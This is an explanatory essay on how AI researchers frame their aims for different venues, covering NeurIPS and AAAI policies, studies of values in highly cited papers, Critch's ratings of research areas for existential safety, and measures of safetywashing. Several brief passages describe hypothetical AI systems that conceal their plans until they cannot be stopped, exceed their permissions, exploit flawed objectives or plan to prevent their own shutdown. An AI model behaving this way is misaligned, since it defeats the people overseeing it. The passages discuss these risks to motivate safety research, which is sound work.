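Researchers write for the people who will judge their work, whether conference reviewers, web forum readers, or colleagues who follow a company's research site. The aim they state therefore depends partly on where they publish. For example, a team that has built a detector that misses fewer pedestrians at night could describe its experiments in several ways.

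| Venue | What the team would have to show |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS, general papers | A result that others can build on, such as a better way of doing a difficult task |
| NeurIPS, "use-inspired" papers | That carmakers or road-safety agencies already needed this, and that the design suits them |
| A security conference | Who would attack the detector, what they could do, and how well it holds up |
| FAccT | Which people the detector misses, and what happens to them |
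| A forum on long-term risk | Why the failure tells us anything about much more capable systems |

The first two rows follow the written instructions for NeurIPS reviewers. The others describe what readers usually look for. The security row would suit the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), for example. A team could honestly satisfy all five audiences, but few papers have room to introduce the work separately for each one.

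### What NeurIPS and AAAI ask for

NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to judge a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality. Significance includes whether researchers or practitioners are likely to use the ideas and whether the paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work. Reviewers also give credit for new understanding or unique data, so a higher benchmark score is only one route to acceptance. The general guidelines don't include whether the work meets a need in wider society.

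The use-inspired category at NeurIPS shapes the aims researchers state by requiring a use case that comes from "the pre-existing needs of users outside the NeurIPS community". Reviewers should reject a use case constructed to make a method look interesting, and they should expect a comparison with whatever the users do now, even if it involves no machine learning. This makes a stated aim easier to check, because a reviewer can ask who the users are. The category suits work on night-time driving better than work on long-term risk, which mostly concerns systems more capable than today's, with no users yet. A researcher concerned with long-term risk would probably submit a general paper, or one under "Concept & Feasibility", a category for ambitious ideas that a single paper can't fully test.

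NeurIPS sorts papers by type of contribution, whatever their goal. In a blog post explaining the categories, NeurIPS (2026) puts a proof about how large a robust model must be under "Theory", a proof that several definitions of fairness conflict under "Negative Results", and a paper that defines a new measure of fairness in a separate track for evaluations and datasets. Reviewers would mainly check the mathematics of the robustness proof, so the paper could include very little about why anyone needs a robust model.

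The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) separates some papers by goal. Its February 2027 conference has a main track, a track on AI for social impact and a track on AI alignment. Language Log's *Alignment* quotes the alignment track's call for papers from the previous conference. The call opens with the argument that, as AI systems become more capable, people must ensure that the systems' goals and actions match human values. This is the usual starting point for long-term safety research. The first topic listed, however, is how to model "a diverse set of human preferences", which a fairness researcher could address by asking whose preferences companies leave out. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which also runs a conference, includes both aims in its name.

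Separate tracks give researchers a reason to adjust their stated aims. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI for Social Impact* (2026) set a full-paper deadline of 28 July, and its *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* (2026) set one of 21 August. If a team missed the first deadline and its work could fit either track, it had 24 days to rewrite its introduction for the second.

### The values in highly cited papers

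In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined what authors present as good about their work. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and marked every sentence that presented a property of the research as desirable. The six researchers started with a list of ethical principles and user rights, added other values as they found them, and ended with 59 values and over 3,500 annotated sentences. They also graded how well each paper connected its project to a need in society.

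| Connection to a need in society | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Mentions no such need | 68% |
| Mentions one but doesn't explain the connection | 17% |
| Partly explains the connection | 11% |
| Explains it rigorously | 4% |

Fifteen percent of the papers cited a social need to justify their work. Only two mentioned that the work might have negative effects, and only one of those discussed them. The sample included papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in video, but these did not mention surveillance or deception.

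Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of papers, followed by generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Birhane and colleagues found that authors consistently measured performance as average correctness, with every case counting equally, and did not discuss alternatives. A carmaker that measured performance this way would choose detector A from the earlier example, which misses 40% of children.

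Robustness research fits these values easily. Among the sentences the team picked at random as illustrations, one reports high "robust accuracy" and counts as performance, and another announces the first attack for a particular threat model and counts as novelty. Researchers could therefore present robustness to a machine-learning audience as a better score or a new method, whatever their reasons for studying it.

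The coding was fairly dependable for the main results. Two people coded 40% of the papers, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.60 for social need and 0.79 for harm, but only 0.45 for the values in each paper. Some percentages changed between the 2021 preprint and the published version. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, a 2022 comment on the study, repeats the preprint's figure of 87% for performance. The published version merged values that the team thought authors used as synonyms, which may explain some of the difference.

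It is harder to tell whether venues caused any of this. Birhane and colleagues argue that authors write conference papers to win over reviewers, so the papers show what authors think reviewers value. That is reasonable, but the study doesn't compare these papers with rejected ones or with papers from other venues. It also chose papers by citations, which favours general tools, such as training methods, whose inventors may have had no single use in mind. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, a 2025 follow-up, used software to look for values across computer science, but left for later work whether those values correlate with citations or funding.

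Birhane and colleagues also recorded where the authors worked and who paid for the research.

| Share of papers with | 2008–09 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| An author from any company | 24% | 55% |
| Any company tie, through authors or funding | 45% | 79% |
| An author from a "big tech" company | 13% | 47% |
| Any tie to a "big tech" company | 21% | 66% |

Highly cited papers seem more likely to have company authors than ICML and NeurIPS papers overall. Birhane and colleagues cite a count by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, who found company authors on 30% of ICML papers and 35% of NeurIPS papers in 2019.

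Birhane and colleagues think the dominant values help concentrate power. For example, authors usually praised efficiency because it allowed larger models, and only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources. They say the growth in company ties is consistent with this argument, but they don't claim to have shown that companies changed the field's values. Companies can also afford the large experiments that attract citations, which would raise their share of this sample even if nobody's goals had changed. Funding is also an unreliable guide to the study's own outlook. Its critique belongs to the fairness and accountability tradition, but an Open Philanthropy fellowship supported Pratyusha Kalluri, one of its lead authors.

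### The NeurIPS impact-statement rule

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible consequences for society, "both positive and negative". They also let technical reviewers refer papers to a team of ethics experts. The new section did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it was not applicable if their work was very theoretical.

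*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of authors opted out, with rates of 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The statements averaged 169 words and ranged from two ("Not applicable") to 4,337, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. In a survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statements, and nearly half had spent less than one, though 16% had asked someone else for help.

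The rule clearly changed the text of papers. Only two of the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues read had mentioned possible harm, while Albert and colleagues found that about half of the 2020 statements on adversarial research discussed some negative impact. The samples differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. It is much less clear whether the rule changed anyone's research, because most authors seem to have written the statement after finishing the work. Ashurst and colleagues noted that the organisers gave little guidance and set no quality standard for the statements. Some authors may also have confused the statement with the section of a grant application where researchers promote the benefits of their work.

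NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. The 2021 organisers said that the authors they surveyed wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how to discuss it. They replaced the section with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. Authors could do so anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page to compensate, but authors could use it for more experiments instead. The change also made the policy harder to evaluate, since researchers could no longer collect one clearly labelled section from each paper.

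A version of this system is still in force. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its handbook that they don't need a "broader impacts" section but must complete the checklist. The completed checklist in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces the current question on impacts, which covers positive as well as negative ones. Authors may answer that it doesn't apply if they explain why. In the guidance, NeurIPS acknowledges that many papers are foundational but asks authors to point out any direct path to a harmful application. The examples include surveillance, so someone who makes face recognition more robust now gets a prompt that the brief official guidance of 2020 may not have provided.

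Neither the checklist guidance nor the accompanying code of ethics includes a direct question about long-term risk. The code lists eight areas of particular concern: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias. Under safety, authors should consider whether people could use their technology to injure or kill, or whether it could do so through side effects. None of the entries mentions extinction or losing control of AI. A researcher mainly worried about either could complete the checklist truthfully without mentioning it.

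### Who writes about society

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) describes the conference as interdisciplinary and invites papers on health, sustainability and social science. Papers on these subjects need not have a doctor or social scientist among their authors. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) measured how often such experts take part in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*. They collected 101,919 AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2014 and 2024, and classified each author by the fields of their earlier publications. They also trained software on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise ethical values, such as fairness and safety, and social topics, such as health care and misinformation.

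Teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists or medical researchers, wrote the most about society. On average, 20.9% of the sentences examined in their papers were societal, compared with 7.8% for teams of only computer scientists and engineers. A societal problem was the main research question in 35% of the first group's papers and 8% of the second's.

But the share of societal sentences written by computer-science teams rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. Computer-science teams wrote about 75% of the papers throughout, so by 2024 their share of societal sentences was almost as large as their share of papers. (The text gives the 75% figure for interdisciplinary teams, but the chart shows that it is for computer-science teams.)

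Markus and colleagues suggest that impact statements and similar measures may have helped to change norms within computer science. Their results only modestly support this. They found no clear trend in how much the field as a whole wrote about society, although a rise among computer scientists could have offset the loss of social scientists. They also mention other explanations, including a general move from basic methods to applications. Some of the change could come from social scientists publishing elsewhere, since the study leaves out specialist journals.

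The measure is also broad. Medical imaging was one of the most frequent societal topics, so a team that improves the analysis of scans would count as societal even if it never considered how a hospital would use the result. The data are incomplete because the researchers' software failed to extract the abstract from 86% of the papers, the conclusion from 35% and the introduction from 18%. The researchers report that 26% of all sentences were societal, which is hard to reconcile with averages of 7.8% to 20.9% for the four types of team. The trend in who writes about society is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

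The study gives readers reason to be cautious about judging a paper's aims from its introduction. A paragraph there on fairness or public health is a weaker sign than it used to be that someone trained in another discipline worked on the project. Computer scientists may well have learned to do this work properly themselves, but counting sentences can't show whether they have.

### A motive left out for academic readers

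The 2021 agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is a documented case of authors leaving out a motive. Hendrycks discussed the decision to keep existential risk implicit both in his newsletter and in "Pragmatic AI Safety", a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already take that risk seriously. In the fifth post, he and his co-authors explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk".

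The post covers many of the same research areas and adds the missing argument. In its case for honest AI, meaning systems that state only what they believe, it describes a machine that conceals its plans until people can no longer stop it. It also predicts that more researchers will soon take up the subject, because "faithful outputs" is an easy idea to promote to the machine-learning community. That phrase describes a similar goal without the frightening scenario. For another area, the post reports the criticism that linking alignment with ethics would intimidate technical researchers. People in this field evidently think about which words will attract or repel colleagues.

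The admission proves that a published motive can differ from a real one. But Hendrycks is the only one of the paper's four authors named as an author of the post, so it doesn't establish why the other three took part. The paper also left out a motive rather than inventing one, so a reader who accepted only the present-day reasons for the research would not have been misled about the research itself.

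If a NeurIPS paper doesn't mention extinction, that is therefore only weak evidence that its authors don't care about it. Forum posts also need caution, because their authors have an incentive to mention it. Someone who studies image noise for practical reasons may add a paragraph about existential risk to interest readers who worry about it, just as a grant applicant might to interest a funder. A stated motive is more believable when the audience is unlikely to reward the author for stating it.

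### Forums and standards of evidence

The long-term safety community does much of its thinking outside peer review. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who studied how the community builds knowledge, pointed to online forums, forecasting and prize competitions. On a forum, writers can publish an argument the day they finish it, and readers respond with comments and votes. Forecasters estimate the probability of future events, such as AI reaching some level of ability by a given date. Prize sponsors choose a question and pay for the answers they think are best.

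These methods suit questions about systems that nobody has built yet. One section of the Pragmatic AI Safety post proposes AI systems that could do original moral philosophy, and its whole entry for current research is "Nothing". A conference reviewer would probably want at least a preliminary result, but forum readers can discuss whether the idea is worth pursuing. The post also prints objections beside each proposal, which conference authors have little reason to do. But the people who vote, forecast and judge prizes may share the author's assumptions. A security reviewer who doubts that any attacker would behave as the author imagines is useful because of that doubt. Company research sites also publish quickly, and the company decides which of its results to release.

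In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes stricter standards for safety and alignment research wherever it appears. Navaie argues that ordinary AI research shows what a system can do, usually on average, while alignment research has to show what a system will not do even in the worst case. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that a system fails are more informative than its benchmark score of 99.9%. The proposed code has eight principles, including independent verification and a careful account of uncertainty. It comes with a scoring guide for venues, funders and laboratories, and levels of disclosure for results that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full.

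Navaie scored ten alignment papers to see how far current work falls short. Nine discussed their limitations or the remaining risk, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie considers the last result the strongest and concludes from its 95% confidence interval (0% to 27.8%) that such checks cannot be common.

This claim is too strong. Navaie coded the ten papers alone, and the interval is consistent with checks in more than a quarter of papers. The test is also very hard for a new paper to pass, because other teams usually can't replicate a result until they have read the paper. A better test would follow each paper for a few years, count later replications, and compare the results with those for ordinary machine-learning papers. Navaie calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one with at least 30 papers and a second coder.

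The proposal would also affect which aims researchers state. Navaie wants papers to provide stronger evidence when they claim to rule out more severe failures. If a venue adopted this rule, researchers who said their method helps prevent a catastrophe would need far stronger evidence than those who reported the same method as an improvement in robustness. Careful researchers might then drop the larger claim, even if preventing a catastrophe was their reason for doing the work.

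## How can work aimed at long-term risk be told from work with other goals?

When people call a project "aimed at long-term risk", they may mean that the researcher intends it to reduce that risk, that it would reduce the risk if it succeeded, or that nobody else would have done it. A project can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

| Invented project | Does the researcher intend to reduce long-term risk? | Would it? | Would someone else have done it? |
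|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher who fears extinction makes pedestrian detectors work better at night | Yes | Probably very little | Yes, because carmakers need it |
| An engineer who wants fewer wrong refunds finds a way to keep AI agents within their permissions, and it also works on far more capable agents | No | Yes | Probably, because customers want it |
| A lawyer designs an audit that stops companies from hiding alarming test results | No | Possibly | Perhaps not |

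Readers mostly have to take researchers' word for their intentions, and researchers adjust their stated motives to suit reviewers. To judge what a project would achieve, readers need a theory of how a catastrophe would happen. They also can't judge whether the project would have happened anyway without forecasting what companies and other researchers will do.

### Critch's scores for ten research areas

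Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, set intentions aside and scored whole fields. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to help people who already cared about existential safety choose what to work on. By existential safety he meant preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally serious as human extinction. He gave each field three kinds of score out of ten, which he called "entirely subjective":

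- Helpfulness is how much contributions to the field would improve existential safety, considering everyone who is likely to use them. A field loses points if its results will mostly go into products that add to the danger.
- Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would gain from learning about the field or working in it.
- Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thought necessary. He estimated it for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030.

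| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to distribution shift | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of how agents decide) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Reducing side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
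| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The neglect score rates how neglected an area is in a given year, which is related to, but different from, whether the work would have happened anyway. Critch gave interpretability a 6 for 2020 and expected a 2 by 2030, partly because companies would need it to develop their products. By these scores, someone who entered the field in 2020 was working on a neglected problem that others would soon take up.

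Robustness and fairness both scored 3 for neglect in 2020. Critch preferred fairness because he thought it more helpful, not because fewer people were working on it.

### Why robustness scored 1 and accountability 8

Critch expected companies to use progress on robustness mainly to release more AI products sooner. He also thought that researchers in the field seldom reflect on society and human values, which leaves them "collectively blind" to the consequences of what they help to build. He rated only one paper on his robustness list as highly valuable to existential safety, Thomas Dietterich's work on robust human organisations, and he admitted that it was not really about distribution shift.

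Critch based his case for fairness and accountability on what he called governance demands, which are social and political pressures for AI to have or avoid some large effect on society. Two examples are "AI technology should be fair" and "AI technology should not lead to human extinction." If meeting a demand would take ten more years of research, companies can tell lawmakers that meeting it is impossible. That excuse is harder to maintain once computer scientists have published a working method. Critch considered preparing such methods in advance the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety.

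By this reasoning, fairness researchers can help prevent extinction without thinking about it, because they show that society can set requirements for AI and that engineers can meet them. Critch hoped for other benefits too, because fairness researchers have to express in code a value that serves society as a whole and consider the people around a system. He also argued that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. A field that took fairness seriously might therefore resist the premature release of systems that concentrate power.

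Critch compared the accountability of technology companies with that of drug companies. A drug company needs certification to develop synthetic viruses, and must follow standard safety procedures and submit to outside audits. In 2020 a technology company could develop a dangerous algorithm in its own laboratory without comparable rules. Critch hoped that researchers who objected to unexplained decisions by AI products would come to object to secretive AI companies too.

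It is uncertain whether they would. The "Gender Shades" audit suggests that publicity can get a company to fix a product, but getting a company to abandon a dangerous experiment that nobody outside knows about is much harder. Critch also conceded that most fairness research had not been done with existential safety in mind, and that technical work on accountability was still highly undeveloped. His high scores are therefore based partly on what these fields could become.

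### Does better robustness make products safer or only earlier?

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, questioned the low robustness score. Critch seemed to assume that companies release a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level. Christiano thought it more plausible that they weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

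Suppose a product scores 50 for reliability and 30 for speed, and each score rises by one point a month. A research breakthrough then adds 10 points to reliability.

| Company's rule for release | Without the breakthrough | With the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability must reach 60 | Release in month 10, with reliability 60 and speed 40 | Release now, with reliability 60 and speed 30 |
| Reliability plus speed must reach 100 | Release in month 10, with reliability 60 and speed 40 | Release in month 5, with reliability 65 and speed 35 |

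Under the first rule, the breakthrough only brings the release forward, while under the second it also makes the released product more reliable. Critch replied that he roughly agreed with the first rule, because reliability dominates real decisions about when to release a technology. Neither of them offered data. But hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model, which turned out to be much less accurate at one of them than its maker had reported. This suggests that companies may have to reach only the level of reliability that buyers can check. If so, independent audits could raise that level, which would support Critch's high score for accountability even if he scored robustness too low.

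Christiano also pointed out that robustness researchers study how to know that a system will keep a property after release when developers can test for it only during training, a problem central to safety. Critch had made a similar point with an example in which society performs some operation a million times, such as handing a task to an AI system. To be even 55% sure that none of these operations goes catastrophically wrong, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each. He asked how anyone could know this from a thousand successful trials if conditions keep changing, and called the problem a special case of distribution shift. Yet he counted this only towards the field's educational value. If robustness research could help to answer the question, it should also have counted towards the field's helpfulness. Critch's reply to Christiano does not resolve this.

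Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, used Critch's argument about governance demands to dispute the score. He argued that most such demands will require AI systems to have some property, such as fairness or never posing as a human. Engineers can identify behaviour with that property and train a system to produce it, but they need robustness research to ensure that the system keeps behaving that way in unfamiliar situations. The objection is strong because it accepts Critch's theory of how research helps but reaches a different conclusion about robustness.

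Other commenters doubted the high scores for fairness and accountability. Daniel Filan argued that many demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective. For example, large companies may influence a regulator to write rules that burden new competitors more than the large companies. Critch disagreed with much of this analysis but accepted the conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands. He valued existing fairness research mainly because it had got people thinking about the problem, and because people fight less when things are fairer.

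Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, questioned whether governments need new technical research. Makers of medical devices, including devices that use AI, already have to document their development process and let a regulator audit it. Governments could require the same of other powerful AI systems immediately. Holtman therefore ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability research lower than Critch did. His objection is convincing for paperwork and audits, but less so for requirements that nobody yet knows how to check, such as proof that a system isn't deceiving its developers.

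### What companies have reason to solve

Critch and Krueger (2020) explain the economic reasoning more fully in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They distinguish one person giving a task to one AI system from many people giving tasks to many systems. A company that can make a powerful system serve one customer well has a reason to sell copies, and its rivals have a reason to build their own. Success with one user and one system therefore soon leads to many users and many systems, which may interact in ways no developer planned for. Critch and Krueger cite as an example the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing firms' use of trading algorithms.

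They also quote Jason Matheny, who called extinction risks market failures because people who pay to reduce them get no noticeable benefit. In one of their scenarios, a company runs a powerful AI system that lacks one key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the system learns the algorithm and becomes unstoppable. Neither group is solely responsible for the result, and each may have had good local reasons to continue its work.

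Together, these arguments suggest that companies will solve many of the problems between a product and its customer but leave, or even worsen, problems that fall on everyone else. This does not separate long-term risk from present harm, because markets can neglect people harmed today for much the same reason that they can neglect the risk of extinction. For example, a pedestrian is not the carmaker's customer, and the maker of a speech recogniser may lose minority users without noticing.

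Others disputed both halves of the argument. In the comments on Critch's post, Nisan doubted that ordinary product checks would make even a single system safe enough, and thought both kinds of problem would need special effort. Christiano asked why firms, governments and markets could not use well-behaved AI to manage the interactions between systems. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not automatically make society healthier. He said systems also have to fit into society by being transparent, visibly beneficial and visibly fair. He thought catastrophe was most likely to come from causes other than individual systems failing to do what their users or makers want.

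Vanessa Kosoy thought the choice depended on which problem is harder, which one people will solve anyway, and whether one has to be solved first. Critch responded with another post about failures on the scale of society. Shah agreed that companies have strong incentives to make AI do what its makers intend, but he had still put the risk of an existential failure of this kind at 10% without extra work by people concerned about the long term. If that estimate is roughly right, research on a problem can be well worth doing even when companies will probably solve it.

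### Fifteen questions for a single paper

Scores for whole fields are of little use in judging any one paper. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes 15 questions that researchers can answer about their own work.

In questions 1 to 4, researchers explain how their work is intended to reduce existential risk, which failures it would directly prevent, which indirect causes it would affect, and in what future situation it might prevent a sudden, large loss of life. If there is no such situation, they can describe another in which the work would be highly beneficial. Questions 5 to 8 are about whether the work is likely to matter. They cover whether the results are fragile, whether it is implausible that any AI system could ever greatly outperform people at the task, whether the approach depends on human reliability, and whether it conflicts with general capabilities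 or profit. If it does conflict with them, companies under competitive pressure may refuse to use it.

In questions 9 to 14, researchers assess whether their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. They have to name a way their work could hasten danger, and say whether it advances ordinary AI tasks or broad goals such as planning and efficiency. They also say whether the ability under study correlates with general intelligence or education in people, which would be some evidence that improving it makes a system more capable overall, and whether the safety gain comes with, or results from, greater capabilities. They can add doubts and clarifications under question 15.

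As an example, Hendrycks and Mazeika completed the questionnaire for the paper by Mądry and colleagues that popularised training on worst-case changes to images. The fairness paper by Hashimoto and colleagues is a useful comparison, since it uses a similar worst-case formula to protect minorities that a service can't identify. The table's answers for the fairness paper are only one possible reading.

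| Question | Robustness paper (Hendrycks and Mazeika's answers) | Fairness paper (possible answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How would it reduce existential risk? | It makes an AI system's objective harder to exploit | It stops a system from gradually abandoning people it serves badly |
| 2. Direct effects | Less gaming of flawed objectives | Fewer harmful feedback loops |
| 3. Indirect effects | Cheaper safety features, sturdier monitoring, better safety culture | Cheaper protection, because nobody has to label the groups |
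| 4. What is at stake? | An AI with power over people's lives satisfies its objective in a way nobody wanted | An AI that distributes medicine loses data on the people it fails, then fails them more |
| 8. Does it conflict with capabilities or profit? | Yes | Slightly, since majority users were a little less satisfied |
| 9. Why does it help safety more than capabilities? | It lowers ordinary accuracy and makes training costlier | It helps the worst-served users, not the average |
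| 10. How might it bring danger closer? | Related methods have improved language models | Better service attracts more users and data |
| 11–12. Does it advance ordinary AI tasks or general goals? | No | Arguable |

Several of these answers depend on judgement. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare a powerful AI system pursuing a flawed objective to an attacker who knows everything about the objective and exploits each of its weaknesses. They admit that limits on pixel changes may be irrelevant to this problem. Mądry and colleagues developed an early tool against catastrophe if the comparison holds, but mainly improved image recognition if it doesn't. The link between a speech recogniser that loses its minority users and an AI that mismanages a country's medicine is about as speculative, so a reader who accepts one needs a reason to reject the other.

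Worst-case training lowers ordinary accuracy and makes models more expensive to train. Under question 9, these drawbacks are evidence that it doesn't advance general capabilities. Under question 8, they are a reason why companies might not use it. Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that other researchers will reduce these drawbacks. But on Critch's account, an inexpensive and effective method would mostly help companies release products sooner.

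Questions 11 and 12 are also hard to apply consistently. Mądry and colleagues tested their method on image classification, one of the most common capabilities tasks, but Hendrycks and Mazeika answered no to both questions because the method itself did not advance capabilities. By the same standard, the fairness paper could get two noes. A stricter reader might answer yes to question 12, which includes "helpfulness", because Hashimoto and colleagues made text prediction more satisfying for users of a minority dialect.

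The question about indirect effects lets in the widest range of work. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that disasters in complex systems seldom have a single cause, so it is a mistake to require every researcher to show a direct link between their work and a disaster. Their list of indirect factors includes audits, documentation, incident reports, whistleblowing and regulation. "Gender Shades" and the hospital study of the sepsis model would therefore both have easy answers to question 3. This breadth fits modern safety engineering, but it makes the question a poor way to tell long-term work from other work.

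The questionnaire does not show what researchers intend either. Question 1 is how the work is "intended" to reduce existential risk, but Hendrycks and Mazeika answered it for a paper that other researchers had written and presented as a step towards secure networks. Their answer describes what the paper might achieve. They say that no single response is decisive, and they also recommend measuring a method's effects on safety and general capabilities separately.

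Hendrycks and Mazeika also rated 12 research problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). They rated adversarial robustness highest for importance and lowest for neglectedness. Their list omits fairness, even though they name equality as a value that economic incentives tend to neglect. Critch gave robustness to distribution shift a helpfulness score of 1 and fairness a 6. These are different kinds of robustness, but the researchers' theories of catastrophe also differ. Hendrycks and Mazeika's case for robustness concerns a powerful system that exploits a flawed objective, while Critch worried more about a society that loses control of many systems.

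### Testing the difference between present and future harm

People often separate the fields by time, counting work on present harms as product safety or ethics and work on future harms as long-term safety. This distinction was easier to draw in 2020, when Critch and Krueger wrote that the AI systems of the day were too limited to pose existential risks. It is much harder now that companies are building capable AI agents.

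Suppose a company postpones the release of an AI agent because the agent did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests. For a customer, this is a present-day product failure, since the agent might change files it has no permission to touch. It is also a long-predicted danger. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines whose operation "we cannot efficiently interfere" with once they have started. Research on keeping such an agent within its limits addresses both problems, so the date of the harm doesn't determine which field the work belongs to.

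The work in this example might have happened anyway, because the company would have a strong commercial reason to solve a problem that was holding up its product. If Critch is right that companies treat reliability as a condition of release, a solution would mainly bring the release forward. But a company may stop improving a model once it is reliable enough to sell.

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain why that might not be reliable enough. They count the "nines" in a success rate p with the formula

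$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Many products reach a level at which the remaining risk is acceptable. If a single failure could be permanent, each additional nine is still worth having because it makes the disaster ten times less likely. An agent that exceeds its authority once in 10,000 tasks might satisfy a small business that checks its accounts. Across a million tasks, the same rate means about 100 violations, and the consequences depend on whether people can undo them.

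A remedy can also work on today's systems and fail on later ones. In Critch and Krueger's example, switching off a malfunctioning machine works well if the machine is simple, but people might be unable to switch off a system that runs food distribution or makes plans to prevent its own shutdown. The company in the earlier example can hold back its agent because the decision is still its own. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a remedy would work on a much more capable system, and whether people could recover if it failed, than to ask when the harm would occur.

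### Arguments for and against keeping the distinction

Critch argued for separate terms because people will continue to use "AI safety" for things like self-driving cars, and he thought existential safety deserved attention in its own right. Christiano, who disagreed with him about much else, strongly supported this. The distinction also helps funders, because a foundation that wants to prevent extinction could otherwise waste money on problems that companies would have solved anyway, or on remedies that will fail when systems become more capable. Critch and Krueger warn that such remedies can also create a false sense of security.

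One argument for dropping the distinction is that the two kinds of work overlap. Critch and Krueger observe that most work relevant to existential safety also applies to smaller problems, and that researchers tend to explain it using those problems because they are more concrete. They call this "a feature, not a bug", since it gives people with different concerns a reason to collaborate. Holtman's proposal shows how this could work in politics, where people who fear extinction and people who want fairer products could support the same documentation and audit rules. Critch and Krueger also warn that people may stop listening if too many debates about existential safety turn out to be about unreasonable fears.

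The distinction is more useful for judging projects than for sorting researchers. A funder can ask who else is likely to develop a method and how it would perform on a much more capable system, without asking whether the applicant worries about extinction.

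## Can measurement separate safety progress from general progress?

Larger models usually score higher on many tests, including some tests of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. The title is their word for presenting a gain in general capabilities as a gain in safety. Two of them, Mantas Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks, had earlier written a questionnaire asking researchers to judge whether their work helps safety more than capabilities. The 2024 study tries to answer a similar question by calculation.

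### How the test works

Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models, which companies have trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which lack that training. All were open models such as Llama and Qwen. They scored each model on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the benchmarks on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then combined the 12 results into one capability score for each model:

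$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

Here z_ij is the standardised score of model i on benchmark j. The weights w_j are the first principal component: the weights, with squares summing to 1, that spread the models out as widely as possible. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all of them, the weights are similar and C_i is close to an average. C_i accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models.

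Next, they scored the same models on each safety benchmark, adjusting the scores so that higher always meant safer. They then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For image models, they used accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, as the capability score.

An invented example with five models shows the last step. Rank 1 is the best.

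| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark X | Squared difference | Rank on benchmark Y | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 14 |

With n models and a difference d between each model's two ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

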